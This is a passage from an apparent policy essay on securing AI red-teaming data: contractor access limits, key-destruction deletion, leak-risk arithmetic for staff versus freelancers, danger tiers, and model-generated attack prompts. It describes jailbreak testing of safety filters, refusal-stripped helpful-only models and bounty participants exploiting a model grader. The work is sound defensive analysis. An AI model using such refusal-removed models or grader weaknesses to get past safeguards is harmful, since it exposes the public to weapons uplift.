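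Letting contractors into the developer's system creates another danger, as the Mythos incident suggests. If a login opens a whole environment, someone who misuses it may find material unrelated to the job. A rater's account should therefore show only the next answer to rate. Someone who needs to question the model can have access to that model alone, with a cap on the number of questions.

Accounts that expire quickly limit the damage from stolen passwords, which the malicious LiteLLM code was designed to collect. A login that expires after eight hours is of little use to someone who buys it a week later. Short-lived accounts don't stop a current worker from sharing access with friends, because the worker can log in again. To catch this, the developer would have to look for odd behaviour, such as one account in use in two places or at all hours. Frequent logins will annoy experts who fit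 the work around a university job, and some will forget how to log back in.

It is hard to prove that a vendor has deleted a file. A signed certificate gives the developer grounds to sue if it is false, but nobody can check every computer for remaining copies. Encryption gives better evidence. The developer encrypts the files, keeps the key on its own system, and destroys the key on the deletion date. Any copies of the encrypted files, including those in backups, are then unreadable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognises this method in its guidance on erasing data. The method doesn't protect against copies a worker made while a file was open, and if the key is lost before the deletion date, the files become unreadable too early.

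An audit can show what a vendor stores. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that the plaintiffs in one of the Mercor lawsuits want a court to order yearly security audits and independent auditors. A yearly audit would have been very unlikely to catch malicious software that was available for only 40 minutes, but an auditor might have asked why the vendor still needed years of interviews, or found that strangers could open its documents. Audits cost money. They also give more people access, so on a weapons project auditors should check lists of files and access records without reading the answers.

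Freelancers often just stop accepting tasks, which makes it hard to remove their access as soon as they leave. The vendor may know that someone has gone while the developer's system still lets them in. NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information include disabling access within a set time after someone leaves. Freelancers' accounts could also close automatically after a week without work. Acting fast will lock out some people who have done nothing wrong, as Scale AI's list of people it had "mistakenly banned" shows. Anyone locked out should still be able to see their pay records and appeal.

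### Why vendors want to keep records

Workers sometimes need the records more than the vendor does. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert said that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she and others went unpaid for tasks that ran over. To contest that, a worker needs records of when they started and finished and what the rules were at the time. If the vendor has deleted everything after 30 days, the worker has no evidence beyond their own account.

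Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* cites New York Magazine's report of three class actions against Mercor over its use of independent contractors, all in the seven months before the breach. US wage law requires employers to keep payroll records for at least three years. The rule doesn't cover genuine contractors, but lawsuits of this kind raise the question of whether the workers are genuine contractors. Once a company expects to be sued, federal courts can penalise it for destroying relevant electronic records, and lawsuits can last for years. A breach can therefore force a vendor to keep data it should have deleted earlier.

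Most of these conflicts become easier if the vendor separates the record of the work from the work itself.

| Reason to keep records | What the vendor needs | What the developer can hold instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pay disputes | Hours, task numbers, rates, rules in force | The text, if someone disputes its quality |
| Lawsuits | Contracts, payments, complaints, access records | Relevant text, sealed and open only to lawyers |
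| Quality checks | A pass or fail for each task | Answers and ratings until the check is finished |
| Repeatable evaluation | Nothing | Prompts, scoring rules and selected answers |

The vendor may still want proof of what a worker submitted, so it can keep a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If the file changes, so does the code, and nobody can practically recover a long text from it. In a dispute, the developer produces the original and both sides check that it matches the code. A hash alone doesn't hide a rating from 0 to 4, because a thief can calculate all five codes and see which one matches. The program should add a long random string to each rating before calculating the code, and the developer should keep that string.

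Quality checks don't require years of storage either. Suppose a rater invents 20% of their scores, and a second expert who can recognise an invented score checks 30 of the rater's scores at random. The chance of finding at least one invented score is 99.9%. If the rater invents only 2%, the chance falls to about 45%, so catching occasional invention requires a larger sample. The developer can finish these checks within a couple of weeks and then delete the material. The drawback is that another expert has to read the sensitive answers.

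Repeatable evaluation is harder to reconcile with deletion. To tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, a developer has to test both with the same questions, and an outside reviewer who doubts an old score needs to see the answer behind it. The developer could delete the answers, keep the old model, and rerun the questions if someone challenges the score. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the new answers may not show whether the old score was right. A copy of a dangerous model with its refusals removed also needs at least as much protection as the answers.

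## Should only trusted staff write the most dangerous attack data?

A developer could have its own employees write and rate the most dangerous material and leave everything else to outsiders, which would keep that material out of a vendor's backups. Nobody seems to have publicly argued for making this a rule, though a few people have come close. Volz reports that Andy Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants only trusted researchers to have AI tools capable of advanced biological research. But Weber was discussing who uses the models, not who writes attacks on them. Even the Frontier Model Forum's most restricted tier, which covers private datasets, can include contractors who need access.

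### The weapons specialists Anthropic and OpenAI wanted

Anthropic and OpenAI were both recruiting specialists for their own staff by March 2026, when Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) drew attention to one of the jobs. A copy of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), gives the salary as $245,000 to $285,000 a year. Anthropic wanted at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and preferably a PhD.

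Besides writing attack data, the specialist designs tests of what Claude knows, works out how an attacker might use it, and helps engineers improve the filters. They also read users' conversations for signs of misuse and respond when someone asks an alarming question.

OpenAI advertised for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at up to $455,000, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. Digi24's *OpenAI și Anthropic angajează experți în arme chimice și explozibili* adds that OpenAI wanted a specialist in threat modelling and researchers for its Preparedness team, which monitors catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. By July, Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). These included jobs for analysts covering nuclear weapons, chemicals and explosives, financial scams, and cybercrime.

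Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher quoted in the BBC report, asked whether it is ever safe to let AI systems handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons. Other critics feared that the specialists would give AI tools knowledge of weapons, even if the companies told the tools not to use it. That fear is a good reason to keep the specialists' work out of the training data of any model that answers the public. It is a weaker objection to testing, because a model doesn't permanently learn anything from a question unless someone trains it on the transcript. The company can also use the work to train a separate filter.

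Others doubt Anthropic's motives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, notes that critics call the company a doomsayer. Anthropic told Axios that it names the exact harm in its job titles to help it recruit the right people.

### Reasons to keep the work in-house

If only staff handle the material, fewer people can leak it, and they all work under one company's security rules. The developer controls their laptops and logins and keeps the access records, whereas a contractor's screenshots may end up with a monitoring company the developer has never dealt with. The developer can also control who enters the building. Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

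A secure building does little to protect dangerous material if staff work on it elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in its advertisement that it expects staff to spend at least 25% of their time in the office, though some jobs may require more. OpenAI was willing to let its biosafety specialist work from anywhere in the United States. To get the security benefits of using staff, a developer would have to require them to write weapons prompts on site.

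Employees also have more to lose by breaking a confidentiality agreement. These agreements can bind both staff and contractors long after the work ends, but a freelancer hired for three weeks risks far less than a specialist with a large salary and shares in the company. Employees' managers also have more time to notice if something is wrong.

Leaks are easier to investigate when the suspects are employees. In September 2026 OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and examined the devices, and OpenAI fired them about a week later. The case didn't involve weapons data, but a developer would find it very hard to investigate 300 freelancers this way when they work for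 a vendor in several countries.

Even so, the investigation has not publicly established who leaked the information. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and the outside researcher denies passing any to reporters. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and denies firing them for raising safety concerns.

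### Reasons to involve outsiders

Few people know enough about nerve agents or dangerous viruses to judge a strong model's answers, and many of those who do already have jobs they like. The leading developers can pay very well, yet The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that they often rely on outside evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. Part of the job of OpenAI's biosafety specialist is to find more outside experts. The shortage will probably get worse, since Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging the answers will require more knowledge as models improve.

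Hiring these experts also has a downside for the public. Axios observes that talent is moving to private companies instead of government. If developers employ most of the people who understand chemical weapons, government institutes will have fewer experts who can check the developers' claims.

Several works argue for outside judgment, but none discusses who should write weapons prompts. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes between tests by a company's own staff, by its contractors and by independent outsiders, and criticizes policy discussions for overlooking the independent ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 10% for its use of third parties to check its safeguards, partly because outside experts only supplemented internal teams. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes legal and technical protections for researchers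 to give companies less control over who tests their models.

These arguments are weaker for paid contractors, who depend on the developer for their fees and usually can't publish what they find. But a contractor can refuse the next job more easily than an employee can resign. David Relman was able to tell a newspaper that a company's fix was inadequate, as long as he didn't name the company. An employee who did that would risk their career. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties.

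A small staff may also imagine too few kinds of attacker. A chemist from a defence laboratory might think of a well-funded team and overlook someone working alone in a garage. Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing testers who differ in profession, age, location and language, among other things. The evidence from Anthropic's 2022 project is mixed, because its staff found a class of successful attack that 324 crowdworkers had missed. This favours using both staff and crowdworkers.

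Staff can also do more damage than contractors if they turn against the company or someone pressures them. A rater may see only one answer at a time, while an employee may have access to unreleased models, the design of the safeguards and years of old attacks. Nobody appears to have publicly used this argument against a staff-only rule, but the companies clearly worry about their own people. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, a recruitment tracker that counted 33 insider-risk jobs at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine.

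People also tend to keep access after they no longer need it. Jasmine Wang, another of the three researchers, said OpenAI had told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier and had opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Whatever happened in her case, a company could forget to remove someone's access to a folder of weapons prompts.

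Trusted staff could include people from outside the company. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, but not to its model designs. A developer could treat a few outside weapons specialists the same way. They would work on its computers under its security rules, while another organisation paid their salaries. They might still not be able to speak freely. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a similar pilot.

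### Six people or a thousand

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are hazardous. One person writes each prompt and two others rate it along with the model's answer, so the hazardous prompts create 300 exposures to dangerous material. The developer could distribute all the work at random among 1,000 freelancers, or assign the 100 hazardous prompts to six employees instead. All the numbers in this example are invented.

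Each freelancer in the large pool writes ten prompts and rates 20. The chance that none of the 30 is hazardous is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so roughly 260 of the 1,000 people see at least one, and most of those see only one. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking what they see, the chance that at least one of the 260 does so is

1 − 0.999^260 ≈ 23%

For six employees with the same chance of leaking, it is about 0.6%.

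But each employee sees 50 hazardous prompts, so a single leak could be far larger. Confining the work to six people makes leaks rarer but bigger, and the average number of leaked copies stays at 0.3 (300 exposures multiplied by 0.001).

Whether that is an improvement depends on how useful the prompts are together. If one leaked prompt did as much harm as 50, the six employees would be about 38 times safer. But if harm grows with the square of the number leaked, 50 prompts do 2,500 times as much harm as one. Counting the harm from one leaked prompt as one unit, the expected harm is then 15 units for the six employees and about 0.4 for the large pool. For the group of six to be as safe as the pool, each employee's chance of leaking would have to be about one in 39,000. Careful vetting and monitoring might achieve that, but six people are too few to confirm such a low rate by observation.

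The six would have enough time. If writing a hazardous prompt takes two hours and rating one takes half an hour, the work would take 300 hours, or 50 hours each. At the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range, spread over a 2,000-hour year, that would cost about $40,000 before benefits. It would cost $21,000 at the $70 an hour Mercor offered some biologists. A large developer could easily afford the extra $19,000.

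Finding six people who know enough is much harder. If the prompts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons equally, each subject has 25 prompts and needs a writer and two raters who know it well. That makes 12 roles, so each of the six employees has to be an expert in two subjects. Even one subject can be too broad for one person, since a virologist may know little about toxins. The employees must also know what is already in the open literature, or they can't tell whether the model gives any uplift. For nuclear weapons, only cleared government staff could compare the answers with real designs, as in Anthropic's arrangement with the NNSA.

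The six don't have to be good at jailbreaks. Someone else can develop an attack using harmless questions, and a specialist can later try it with a hazardous one. An attack that works on a harmless question may fail on a hazardous one, so the specialist would sometimes have to send it back without explaining exactly what went wrong.

Twelve people would be better than six. Each would need to know only one subject and would see 25 hazardous prompts instead of 50, while the chance of any leak would rise only to about 1.2%. The project would also be more likely to survive a resignation. Some of the 12 could be outsiders working on the developer's premises.

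### Sorting material by danger

The developer doesn't know beforehand which 100 prompts will be hazardous. Writing a prompt exposes the writer to it, so the developer has to sort the work by subject and type of question when ordering it. Biology laboratories similarly choose precautions for a microbe before anyone handles it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested borrowing the protocols that pharmaceutical companies use for dangerous biological material. According to The Irish Times, he was discussing scientists' access to powerful models, but the idea would suit attack data too.

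No developer appears to have published such a scheme for attack data. It might look like this:

| Level | Material | Writers and raters | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Insults, scams, crude requests for weapons instructions | Freelancers | Vendor's platform, with the model's safeguards on |
| Restricted | Working jailbreaks, technical questions close to weapons work | Vetted contractors | Developer's system, with no downloads |
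| Closed | Specialists' weapons questions, detailed answers, expert ratings | A few staff and named outside experts | Separate computers on the developer's premises |

Sorting will sometimes go wrong. Suppose the developer correctly identifies 95 of the 100 hazardous prompts but also sends 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones to the closed level. The specialists then receive 194 prompts instead of 100, about half of them harmless. Five hazardous prompts still reach the freelancers and cause 15 exposures, down from 300. The developer could reduce exposures further by sending the specialists more borderline material.

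If a crude prompt gets a dangerous answer, the system should hide the answer from the freelancer and move the whole record up a level.

The scheme also creates a security risk, because a thief who finds the folder for the closed level will know exactly what to steal. Staff may also start putting harmless material there to avoid blame, until so many people need access that the level no longer protects anything. Someone would have to review the contents regularly and move harmless material to a lower level.

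### Letting AI write the prompts

Anthropic had models, rather than people, write much of the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it tested with bounties. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the subjects the filters should allow or block. According to Sharma and colleagues, a helpful-only model then wrote questions on those subjects, with both harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals. The team multiplied the examples by translating and rephrasing them, and used a model to invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones.

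This works well for training a filter, which has to detect a dangerous subject but not whether a recipe would succeed. In automated tests, Claude with filters for chemical weapons refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. But software generated those attacks, and people are more inventive, as the successful attacks in Anthropic's public demonstration showed. Anthropic kept using human attackers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a later version.

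AI is less suitable for measuring uplift. A model may miss a dangerous question for the same reason it can't answer it, and it may write a convincing answer that is wrong, so somebody who knows the subject has to check its work. In the example, if AI writes the 100 hazardous prompts and two people still rate each one, exposures fall only from 300 to 200.

The developer could have people check just a sample. If two raters each read the same 20 prompts, there are only 40 exposures. But if five of the 100 prompts are faulty, there is about a 32% chance that the raters will find none of them.

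Using another model to check the material creates its own problems. In Anthropic's first bounty, models wrote the scoring rubrics and graded the answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than weaknesses in the filters, and that the grader had trouble distinguishing harmless knowledge from useful instructions. A developer that relied only on such a grader could overestimate the danger or miss it.

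An AI system can also produce thousands of hazardous questions and answers overnight, far more than a few specialists could write in months. An engineer who runs it doesn't need to know any chemistry but has access to a model that answers almost anything. The developer should restrict access to that model as tightly as access to the finished data, and have the system generate no more than the project needs.

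Ahmad and colleagues describe a way to combine human and AI prompt writing. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like those from human red-teamers. In the example, specialists could write ten hazardous prompts and AI the other 90. Two raters would each read all ten human prompts and 20 of the AI's, which makes 70 exposures, including the writers', instead of 300. The other 70 AI prompts would be stored unread, and the developer would have to protect them without knowing exactly how dangerous they were.
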